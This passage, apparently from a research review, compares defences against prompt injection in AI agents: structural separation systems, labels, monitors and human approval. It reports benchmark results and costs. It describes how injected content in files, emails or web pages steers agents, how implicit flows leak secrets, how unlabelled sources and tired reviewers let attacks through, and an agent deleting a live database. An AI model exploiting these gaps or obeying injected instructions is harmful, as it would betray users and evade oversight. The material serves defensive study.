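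In its general form, the trusted-action policy requires both the action and its arguments to be trusted, but the version Costa and colleagues tested checked only the action. That reopens the gap in Willison's original design. If the quarantined model takes an account number from a file someone has tampered with, this version would allow a payment to that account, because the planner's decision to pay is still trusted.

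### How many tasks FIDES completed

Costa and colleagues also tested the agents without an attack, using GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. In the table, "labels only" means an agent that tracked labels and obeyed the policies but hid nothing from the planner. The completion rates are for o1.

| Setting | Tasks that depend on content | No defence | Labels only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
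| Office workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the labels-only agent 44% and FIDES 61%. Hiding untrusted text therefore made it possible to complete many of the tasks that the policies had prevented, particularly in Slack. Travel was the exception, since the policies allowed many of the necessary tools there even in an untrusted context. They therefore blocked few of the labels-only agent's tasks, while FIDES still had to work with variables.

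FIDES completed 78% of tasks with o1 when its policies were off. This suggests that the extra work of handling variables accounts for about 6 points of the drop from 84% to 61%, and the policies account for about 17.

The drop was largest in banking and Slack, which have the most content-dependent tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action policy is supposed to prevent when the file is untrusted. Even a better model would need an exception to the policy or a person's approval to follow those instructions.

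FIDES averaged 50% with GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variables or read untrusted data it didn't need. In one Slack task, the model fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The agent also completed at least one task by luck. The user had asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions. It decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had seen only data marked as trusted. But anyone who can send a payment can choose its amount, so even the amount may give an outsider some influence over the agent's actions.

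### Information that labels don't follow

Denning distinguished explicit information flows from implicit ones. An explicit flow copies data, or something computed from it, to a new place. In an implicit flow, whether an action happens reveals information. Suppose an agent emails a supplier only if a confidential budget has money left. Even if the email contains nothing from the budget, the supplier can infer from its arrival that money is available.

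FIDES's confidentiality guarantee covers explicit flows, in which the agent's output contains secret data, but not implicit flows, in which secret data only influences what the agent does. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because preventing both would essentially mean banning outwardly visible actions after the agent had used a tool that might read secrets. In Dongol's example, an agent sends either 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is secret, so both messages pass the label check, but which one the agent sends can reveal private information.

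### Putting labels on real data

Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the toolkit hides untrusted results by default, but developers must label their data sources themselves. If they forget to label one, the system treats its data as trusted and public. An attacker who controlled that source could then influence the planner without triggering the trusted-action policy.

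Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, instead marks such data as unknown. The agent can work with the data, but a later policy check fails if it requires the missing label and no approved process can supply one.

Broad labels are easier to set up but can be wrong. Microsoft and GitHub's connector labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. If an employee pastes an email from a customer into a private repository, the agent will treat it as trusted.

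Labels can also become so restrictive that they stop being useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label. Its suggestions include estimating how much of each source remains in a result and using digital signatures to identify trustworthy material, such as official documentation. Code would still have to check what the agent did with that material.

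APPA limits the spread of labels by creating temporary copies of the agent. A copy reads the untrusted content, so only the copy's context becomes untrusted. It then returns an answer from a fixed set of choices, and the original agent continues with its context unchanged. The copy can still choose a false answer, so developers have to decide whether the original agent may rely on that answer.

Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check of only the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA instead works out the label that the call would produce and blocks the call before the tool opens the file. In 1,320 test runs with these protections, the researchers observed no successful attacks, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks.

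## What does structural separation cost, and what does it leave unprotected?

An agent with structural separation completes fewer tasks, uses more computing power and takes more work to set up. The separation stops untrusted content from determining the agent's consequential actions, but it doesn't ensure that those actions are correct or that the text in them is true.

### Tasks the agent no longer finishes

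Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of task completion in early AgentDojo evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. Some later tests found larger losses. *Trident* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reran both systems on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks. In 43 of the new tasks, part of the plan depends on untrusted content. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with completion rates measured without an attack:

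| Agent | AgentDojo tasks completed | Cost per run | ReplanInject tasks completed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | $0.012 | about 86% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | $0.034 | 7.4% | $0.063 |
| FIDES | 25.8% | $0.025 | 4.4% | $0.032 |

Nobody could approve a blocked action in these tests, so the comparison favours the undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues make the same point about earlier evaluations.

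The cost of structural separation also depends on the model. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weights models, most of them small. Agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. Many failures came from the programs that CaMeL requires its planner to write. With one model, 68% of attempts ended without a runnable program.

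Supporters of separation expect this loss to shrink as planners improve, and there is some evidence for that. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of attempts without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. But Xu and colleagues found no significant trend with capability across all 15 models, and even a better planner can't plan for information it has no way to predict.

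### Why open-ended tasks suffer most

Suppose a caterer emails an invoice and several other requests after a staff event, and a user asks an agent to deal with whatever the email requests. An ordinary agent reads the email and then decides what to do. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the email is read, without knowing whether the caterer wants a payment, a guest list or a reply.

*Trident* uses a similar example and reports how CaMeL failed on such tasks. In 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task 116 times. In 574 runs, its policy blocked an action because it depended on untrusted data, even though the action contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

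Tasks can also change as the agent works. A shopping site may ask the agent to log in before paying, then send a code by email. These instructions come from outside, but the agent has to follow them to finish the purchase. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks like this, covering shopping, software projects and daily errands. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 60%.

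CaMeL scores zero on AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to revise its plan, but that score doesn't show how often people give agents such tasks. The researchers counted only 6 among AgentDojo's 97 tasks. AgentDojo may therefore make separation look more practical than it would be for a general assistant. AgentDyn would be a poor guide to how practical separation is for an agent that only files invoices.

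Some requests give the agent almost nothing to check its actions against. If a user writes "do what Jane's email says", the email determines what the agent should do, and no policy can always distinguish Jane's instructions from an attacker's. A more specific request, such as one that names the event and the account to pay from, gives the policy something to enforce.

Trident is designed to recover some of the lost flexibility by letting the planner learn a limited amount from untrusted text. The planner can receive answers from a fixed range, such as yes or no, but not free text. Code counts the bits in each answer, one for a yes or no and three for a choice among eight options, and deducts them from an influence budget, β. Signals such as a refused action draw on a separate feedback budget, σ. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^(β+σ) different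 courses of action.

Trident completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject runs under attack, depending on the model. Completion fell to between 22% and 41% when the choice of actions depended on the content, as in the caterer example. The limit on influence probably contributed little to Trident's security. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for feedback, and even 24 bits allow nearly 17 million courses of action. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, and *Trident* credits the results to hidden text, policies and user review.

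### Extra computation

In the GPT-4.1 tests, a CaMeL run cost nearly three times as much as an undefended run on AgentDojo and nearly five times as much on ReplanInject. The difference on AgentDojo is about two cents a task, which a single user would hardly notice, but a company running a million such tasks a month would pay about $34,000 instead of $12,000.

CaMeL also used more computation in other tests, though the increase varied. Xu and colleagues found that it used 3.3 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because a model may need up to ten rounds to repair a faulty program. *DefenseComposer* (2026) measured 4.86 times as many. Users may notice the delay more than the price, since *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL and a similar defence took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent.

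The overhead depends heavily on the design and the task. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many. CaMeL calls its planner once, but FIDES calls its planner at every step with the full history of the task.

CapLite, a simpler form of separation, used 39% fewer tokens than the undefended agent, and none of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Before the agent reads any outside content, CapLite's planner lists all the actions that change something. Code then allows each action only if the user's request, or a later confirmation, states the details that matter, such as the recipient or the amount. The main drawback was that CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as CaMeL.

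### Writing policies and labelling data

Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential, which sources are trustworthy and who may read each kind of data. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL on a new benchmark, which meant writing policies for the benchmark's actions and setting trust labels for individual fields in each tool's results. An email, for example, could need one label for the sender's address and another for the message. A company would have to do similar work for its own tools and revise it whenever the tools changed.

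In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers call the need for users to write and maintain security policies an important limitation. Willison is nervous about any design that requires this of ordinary users. After two decades in application security, he still finds Amazon's system for setting cloud permissions hard to understand. He hopes that well-chosen defaults and a clear interface will make most of this work unnecessary.

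Wang and colleagues see a deeper problem with asking users to label data, which is that few people think about where each piece of information in their files and messages came from and where it may go next. They suggest starting with a simple choice between trusted and untrusted sources and adding finer labels as people gain experience.

Having a model write the rules has worked poorly so far. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose model-written rules missed nearly 30% of the necessary restrictions. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes the policy, and attacks got through with 14 of their 15 models.

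Supporters have two better answers. The first is to derive policies from information developers already provide. CapLite does this with ordinary code, which reads each tool's name and description and treats verbs such as "send" or "pay" as signs of a consequential action. It blocks tools it can't classify, so an unusual name makes a task fail rather than creating a security gap.

Rough policies may be enough when a person handles the exceptions. *Trident* compared its hand-written policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and sent most other unplanned actions to the user. Without an attack, task completion was nearly the same, at 60.0% with the generic policies and 60.7% with the hand-written ones. With the generic policies, the user got slightly more questions, and more attacks would have succeeded if the user had approved everything (5.8%, compared with 4.1%). This was a single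 round of tests with one model, but it suggests that a company could start with simple rules if it accepts relying more on the user.

### What the guarantee does not cover

An agent can still take a permitted action that contains false information. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three suppliers' quotes and email the summary to a manager. One supplier's document misleads the quarantined model into reporting a price that is too low. The email reaches the right person and passes every policy, but the manager picks the wrong supplier. CapLite's guarantee does not cover the text of messages or final answers, and Trident does not check whether content is true. Policies can still limit some of the damage. For example, a cap on payments applies even if an invoice is false.

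Separation also does little about a model's own mistakes. If the user's calendar contains two dental appointments, the planner may cancel the wrong one even though all the data is trusted and correctly labelled. Trident's developers examined 48 failed runs and found that in 27 of them the planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool. Trident doesn't ask the user about an action if all the action's inputs are trusted, so it could cancel the wrong appointment without a prompt. Separation is meant to stop attacks rather than mistakes, so a company that removed its approval prompts after adopting separation would lose a chance to catch ordinary errors.

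The guarantee also fails if someone marks an untrusted source as trusted. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026) describes a system for browser agents in which website operators label the parts of each page. On a site the user trusts, anything unlabelled counts as trusted. If a shop forgets to label its customer reviews, a stranger's review reaches the planner as though the shop had written it. Trident instead treats every source as untrusted unless an administrator marks it as trusted. An omission then causes a blocked action or an unnecessary question, but the administrator can still trust the wrong source.

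Finally, the code that enforces the rules can have faults. For example, if a program combines a private file with a public one but keeps only the public file's label, the policy would let the agent post the private text. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 permission systems they surveyed had enforcement code that had been proved correct. They argue that proving the code correct would be worthwhile because it is a small part of the agent and everything else depends on it.

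Trident's developers used a proof checker to verify the security guarantees for a mathematical model of its enforcement code, then separately verified selected parts of the real program. They leave the rest for future work. Even a complete proof would hold only if the tools behave as described and the administrator's trust decisions are sound.

### When a blocked action becomes a question

A policy can detect that an action depends on untrusted content, but not whether the user wanted it. An unexpected payment to a supplier, for example, might be fraud or a payment the user wanted the agent to make. If the system refuses, the task may fail, so many designs ask the user instead.

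Asking the user for approval lets FIDES complete many of the tasks it would otherwise fail. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 38.1% of AgentDojo tasks without approvals and 84.5% when the researchers granted every request, compared with 86.6% for the undefended agent. But FIDES's guarantee no longer covers an action that fails the policy once the user approves it. On ReplanInject, also with Sonnet 4.5, no attacks succeeded against FIDES without approvals, while 6.0% succeeded when the researchers granted every request, about half the rate for the undefended agent.

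SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task, so someone who gave it 20 tasks a day would answer about 37 prompts. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who could always tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

CaMeL's developers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". They say it is hard to balance security with a good user experience, and mention user fatigue in particular. Willison agrees, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when tired from jet lag.

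Kolluri and colleagues reply that separation should be compared with agents that ask before every consequential action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when it can't show that an action follows the policy. Their system, PRUDENTIA, can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving individual actions. In their earlier example of an email with ten to-do items, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can carry out all ten without asking again.

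Endorsement gives people fewer decisions and more reason to take each one seriously. But a mistake can also do more harm, because the agent treats the whole email as trusted from then on. If the user misses an injected instruction among the ten items, the agent is no longer protected against it. PRUDENTIA therefore depends on the user reading the email properly, much as plan approval depends on the user reading the plan.

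Trident limits the effect of a careless approval. An administrator sets limits that neither the agent nor the user can exceed. If those limits allow payments only to suppliers on file, Trident blocks a payment to an unknown account without prompting the user. When it does prompt the user, approval covers only that exact action, once. This protects users from some of their own mistakes, but a legitimate new supplier has to wait for the administrator.

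### Agents that operate a screen

The 57% figure from Foerster and colleagues' tests of CaMeL understates how much separation reduces the performance of screen-operating agents, because it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent completed 28% of the 109 tasks in that test. Five attempts are reasonable in a test that resets the computer each time, but a user may not be able to undo a failed attempt on a real account.

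To stop branch steering, in which a misleading page sends the program down the wrong prewritten path, the researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation. Their attacks got past both checks, and stricter checks caused more false alarms. They argue that the attacker is still limited to actions already in the plan, which someone can inspect in advance. They also found that task completion depended mostly on the planner, so better models should help.

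SPIDES uses labels in browser agents that read a text version of each page. The user lists the websites they trust, and the operators of those sites label individual parts of their pages. SPIDES hides untrusted or private text from the planner, much as FIDES does. Since the user may be logged in to any trusted site, SPIDES treats clicks there as consequential and asks for approval if untrusted content could have influenced them.

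Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five recent models on 28 simulated websites. It completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, with approvals where necessary, and blocked every attack. In the attack tests, the researchers let the attacker choose the model's output whenever untrusted text reached a model, so the blocking didn't depend on how well the models resist injected instructions.

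SPIDES depends on accurate labels, which the researchers themselves added to the simulated sites. They argue that real operators could add such labels because they already provide similar information for accessibility tools. The comparison seems optimistic because an accessibility label describes what a button does, while a security label requires deciding who may read the information beside it. The labels also name websites rather than individual people, so SPIDES can miss a leak from a private page to a public page on the same site.

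### Sandboxes and fixed permission rules

A sandbox is much easier to adopt than full separation, but it doesn't track why the agent chose an action. If an injection tells a coding agent to delete part of the project it is working on, a sandbox that allows edits to the project will allow the deletion.

Fixed permission rules have the same gap. ceLLMate, a research system for browser agents, blocks web requests that fall outside a policy for the user's task. Zverev and colleagues note that ceLLMate does not track whether untrusted content influenced the requests it allows. If the task is to buy headphones, for example, a fake review might still affect which pair the agent buys.

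Unlike separation, these limits protect against mistakes as well as attacks. An agent that can't reach a company's live database can't delete it, for example. But the limits have to cover the right resources. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent access to it during development work. A tighter sandbox would prevent such accidents but might also block work that the user needs.

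### Where separation is in use

None of the 21 agent products in Wang and colleagues' April 2026 survey let users label data as trusted or untrusted, although the survey could have missed labels that a company used internally.

Michael and Roesner likewise saw little sign of the formal rules common in research when they tried five commercial agents. They also describe a gap in the research systems CaMeL and FIDES, which set policies for a whole product, so users with different preferences get the same rules. This spares users from writing policies but gives them less control.

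Microsoft has taken FIDES beyond research code by including an experimental version in Agent Framework, and *Trident* ran its FIDES tests on version 1.21 of the framework. But the inclusion of FIDES in a toolkit doesn't show how many finished products use it. Developers can set the labels without showing them to users, so users don't have to understand them. This avoids much of the difficulty Wang and colleagues describe, provided the developers label their sources correctly.

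## How do the two approaches compare when tested together?

Structural separation can remove most of an agent's approval prompts without reducing the number of tasks it completes, and it limits the damage when a person approves something harmful. Two papers from 2026 that test both defences together support this. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often agents need a person's approval with and without separation. Aljumaily and colleagues compared the harm that gets past a reviewer alone, a program that checks tool calls alone, and both together.

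Neither paper tested real reviewers. Kolluri and colleagues assumed the reviewer never approves an attack, and Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful requests before fatigue sets in. By comparison, the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6%.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues define approval load as the number of tool calls that fail the policy, added up over the tasks the agent completes:

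approval load = sum of *v*(run) over all completed tasks

Here *v*(run) is the number of calls in one run that need a person's approval. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task. TCR@0 covers tasks completed with no approvals, and TCR@∞ allows any number.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with zero, one and four approvals, and fails the last after six blocked calls. Its approval load is 5, and its TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@4 is 75%.

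The six blocked calls don't count towards the load. In most failed runs, the agent kept retrying blocked actions, and the researchers expected a person to notice and stop it. But a real user would still have to answer some of those prompts before stopping the agent. The load also falls when an agent completes fewer tasks, so it means little without the completion rate.

### What counts as a fair comparison

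Earlier evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES compared the defended agent's TCR@0 with the undefended agent's TCR@∞.

In AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's o3-mini model, FIDES, which uses structural separation, completed about twice as many tasks without human help as an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action (50.1% against 24.3%). When both agents could ask as often as they needed, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than the ordinary agent (64.3% against 62.5%).

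This correction assumes that the ordinary agent would ask for approval. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. For people who work that way, the realistic alternative to separation is an agent that completes 62.5% of the tasks and never interrupts them. With separation, they would either get fewer tasks completed or lose some time. The argument for separation is much stronger for a company that already requires approval for every consequential action.

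### How much labels reduce the load

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents, all of which could ask for approval. The first asked before every consequential action. The labels-only agent asked only when an action failed a policy. FIDES also hid untrusted text from its planner, and PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own system, extended FIDES with a planner that knew the policies. These are the results with o3-mini, averaged over five runs of AgentDojo's 97 tasks:

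| Agent | Approval load | Completed without help | Completed with at most one approval | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Labels alone cut approvals by a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. The agent that always asked needed at least one approval in 61% of the tasks it completed, compared with 15% for PRUDENTIA.

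PRUDENTIA did best with GPT-5, the strongest model in the test. Its load was 7.3, or about one approval for every 11 completed tasks, compared with 52.0 for the agent that always asked. It completed 72.7% of all tasks without help.

PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With o3-mini, the difference in approval load is small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, PRUDENTIA needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES (23.8 versus 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without help. Kolluri and colleagues' finding that PRUDENTIA consistently reduces the load therefore holds only for the reasoning models they tested.

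The policies also affect how many approval prompts the user gets. Kolluri and colleagues reused policies that Costa and colleagues had tested, which don't check where the details of a payment came from. The agent that always asks for approval would at least show the payment to the user. A stricter policy that checked this would close the gap but prompt the user more often.

*Flowsh* (2026) found a similar reduction in approvals with a command-line tool that tracks labels as an agent works. Compared with a sandbox setting called Lax, the tool cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by a factor of 5.8 on a set of knowledge tasks. The agent's completion rate also fell, by 9.7 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 7.9 on the knowledge tasks. Only 29 of its 181 completed Terminal-Bench runs included an approval request. Another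 86 runs failed, 21 of them because the tool shuts down background processes when a command ends, a limitation that better engineering might remove.

### Planning around the policies

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may read untrusted text it doesn't need without any warning that its next action will require approval. In PRUDENTIA, each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner tracks whether it has read anything untrusted. Before it reads hidden text, it must write down why it needs the text and which actions it expects to take afterwards.

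In one test, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day, with a summary of each, and then asks for a password-reset link from a recent email. The planner determines that neither request requires a consequential action, so it reads the appointments and the email and completes the task without asking the user for approval.

The same example shows that a system can show users few approval prompts and still leave a risk unchecked. The policies cover the agent's actions but not its reply, where the link appears. If the email were fake, the user would receive a fraudulent link without an approval prompt.

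When a task does require consequential actions after the planner reads untrusted text, PRUDENTIA chooses the option that interrupts the user less. If it predicts one such action, it reads the text and asks the user to approve the action. If it predicts several, it asks the user to endorse the text, which marks it as trusted. For tasks whose steps depend on untrusted content, this choice helped reduce the load on the user by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with FIDES.

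The planner can choose badly between these options, but it can't skip a required prompt, because code outside the model determines when one is needed. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompt to future work and warn that an attacker may try to manipulate what it shows.

This planning uses more computation. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost roughly 4 to 6 US cents per task, compared with 2 to 3 cents for FIDES and about 1 cent or less for the labels-only agent. People took a median of 16 seconds to answer even the simplest approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, so paying a few cents to avoid one could be worthwhile. But GPT-4o is the only model with published costs, and with it PRUDENTIA asked for more approvals than FIDES.

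### Approving an email or approving ten actions

In Kolluri and colleagues' example of an email with ten to-do items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If an attacker had added an eleventh item telling the agent to send the user's contacts to a stranger, a user approving each action separately could refuse that one and allow the other ten. A user giving a single endorsement would have to notice the extra item while reading the email.

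A perfect reviewer would stop the attack under either method, but the risk is distributed differently when the reviewer can make mistakes. Suppose the attacker adds three harmful items, and the user has a 13.6% chance of refusing each harmful action or of rejecting the email. With separate approvals, an average of 2.6 of the three actions run. With endorsement, all three run 86.4% of the time and none run otherwise, so the average is also 2.6. Endorsement therefore doesn't increase the expected number of harmful actions in this example, but it allows all three after a single mistake.

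It is unclear whether people are better at spotting a harmful item in an email or a harmful action in an approval prompt. Endorsement requires far fewer decisions: five such emails would need 5 endorsements or 50 approvals, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. But an approval prompt can name the stranger who would receive the contacts, while a harmful item in an email may be buried in a long message.

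PRUDENTIA has no similar shortcut for private data. The user can't mark a confidential file as safe to share in general, because whether sharing is safe depends on the recipient and the situation, so the agent has to ask the user about each transfer that the policies don't allow.

Another option is to have the user approve a description of the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, a system that checks whether every later value and action is consistent with that description. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their credit card balance, an agent that confirms every call would make them check the balance and then the calculated amount, while PAUTH checks both automatically. In its tests, 44 tasks required at least three tool calls and 26 at least five, so one approval could replace several. This is safer than endorsement because the user approves their own request instead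 of a stranger's text. But it would be less useful for the to-do list, because the user's request doesn't include the ten items.

### Tests on simulated websites

Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents that uses copies of the discussion site Reddit and the software project site GitLab. The user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, and the attacker places instructions in the text of the page. They tested four models on 84 cases each.

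The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 per task because every click, keystroke or visit to a new page counted as consequential. PRUDENTIA also completed more tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the other, because the injected instructions no longer interfered with its planner.

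These tasks suit separation unusually well. The agent can upvote a post or add a comment without reading the post, so PRUDENTIA never has to pass the untrusted text to its planner. A request to report abusive posts would be harder, since the right action would depend on that text. The attack rates also count every case where the ordinary agent abandoned the user's task, so they can't be used to work out how many attacks a reviewer would have stopped.

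### A monitor tested with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues tested a simpler defence than FIDES. The model reads untrusted content and chooses its own actions, but a program called a monitor checks each tool call before it runs. The strictest version allows only the calls and arguments that the user's task requires and restricts where confidential data can go. An injection can still lead the model to propose a harmful action, but the monitor blocks that action unless the task allows it.

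The researchers built 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools for work such as sending email, editing files and changing industrial settings. They ran two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack episodes for each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
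| Thorough checks of arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Strictest monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor stopped nearly all of these attempts.

Every successful attack used the same task, in which the agent has to write a status report about pressure. The injection makes the agent write a false report. The monitor can confirm that the agent is allowed to write to the report file but can't check whether the contents are true.

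The monitor didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed. The larger model completed 99% with or without it. The smaller model completed 50% without the monitor and 71% with it, because the monitor also blocked unauthorised actions the model took by mistake when there was no attack.

The low attack rates partly result from the test's design, since the researchers used the same list of authorised actions to write the strictest policy and to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A company would have to work out which actions each task requires, and its list would have gaps. The attacks also used fixed text, although rewording an injection would not make the monitor allow an action outside the task.

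### A simulated reviewer, alone and behind the monitor

No person took part in those tests. To study approval prompts, Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who refuses a harmful request with this probability:

chance of refusal = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

*L*, the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task, represents fatigue. *k*, the number of earlier attack attempts and approval requests, represents an attacker wearing the reviewer down. With 0.57 requests per ordinary task, the reviewer has about a 75% chance of refusing the first harmful request. After ten earlier requests, the chance falls to about 36%.

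The simulation gives each action a severity from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, running a system command 8 and leaking confidential data 10. The harm in an episode is the severity of the worst unauthorised action that runs.

Review alone reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt from 63% to 18%. But review made no difference to average harm against a compromised model, which obeys every injection and keeps trying different attacks. The average was 10, the same as with no defence. When the researchers removed fatigue and the effect of repeated requests, a severe action still ran in 92.6% of episodes. This is because a person who refuses each harmful request 90% of the time has a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25, if each decision is independent.

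With the strictest monitor and no reviewer, the compromised model caused an average harm of 0.69. Adding a reviewer reduced this to 0.26 and cut the share of episodes with a successful attack from 23.1% to 8.7%. No severe actions ran in either case. The reviewer had to answer 0.57 requests per ordinary task.

The reviewer reduced harm only when the system asked about milder actions, such as writing a report, after the agent had read untrusted content. Asking about the most severe actions had no effect on harm because the monitor had already blocked every unauthorised one. When the system stopped asking about severe actions that the monitor already covered, requests fell by a third and harm didn't rise.

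That saving is riskier with a weaker monitor. One simulation used thorough argument checks but no task-specific limits. When the system failed to detect untrusted content, reducing review of severe actions raised the share of episodes with a severe action from 1.7% to 7.7%. The researchers therefore recommend that each layer work even when another fails.

These figures follow from the researchers' assumptions, some of which their own measurements contradicted. For example, they assumed that a model would become steadily more likely to obey as the attack text became stronger, but in their tests the smaller model obeyed one of the middle levels half the time and the strongest level about 4% of the time. The monitor's results depend less on such assumptions.

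### Missing rules and a limit on requests

A real policy would probably be incomplete, so Aljumaily and colleagues also removed some of the monitor's rules at random. The table shows the average harm from a compromised model:

| Share of rules present | Monitor alone | Monitor and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

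With a fifth of the policy's rules missing, adding a fairly attentive simulated reviewer cut the harm by half. Completing the policy without adding a reviewer would have reduced the harm slightly further, to 0.69.

The researchers also tested a limit on how many approval requests an agent can make in one episode, after which the system automatically refuses any more. With review alone, average harm fell from 10 to 2.25 with a limit of one request, to 4.40 with a limit of two, and only to 9.80 with a limit of eight. With review behind the strictest monitor, a limit of one reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04.

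In these tests, a limit of one lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks only slightly, by about four percentage points with review alone and about half a point with review behind the monitor. But the simulated tasks were short. An agent working through the ten-item to-do list would have to stop after the first approval unless the user could endorse the whole email. An attacker could also use up the limit and leave the agent unable to ask about a legitimate action, but the study excluded this kind of disruption.

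### Replacing the ideal reviewer with real ones

The next table shows the chance that the reviewer approves at least one harmful request when an attack produces one, three or ten of them. It uses refusal rates from the two papers' assumptions and from experiments with people, and treats each decision as independent.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | One request | Three requests | Ten requests |
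|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed by Kolluri and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Assumed by Aljumaily and colleagues, before fatigue | 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| People using the consent ledger | 75.8% | 24% | 56% | 94% |
| People using a conventional prompt | 45% | 55% | 91% | over 99% |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the rates for the consent ledger and the conventional prompt, but the rate for Anthropic's testers is probably closer to the rate in everyday use.

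A tester's decisions may not be independent of each other. If about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, the careful ones would keep refusing, and the figure in the last row would stay at 86% however often the attacker tried. A person might also become suspicious after the first strange request. In either case, most testers would still be an unreliable defence, because they approved the first dangerous command they saw.

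The simulated reviewer's fatigue also differs from what Anthropic measured. With review alone, the simulated reviewer refuses about 74% of harmful requests at first and 13.6% after about 23 requests. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% even early in a session, so most of their failures happened before fatigue could have had much effect, and a limit on requests would not have prevented them.

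### What still holds with a weaker reviewer

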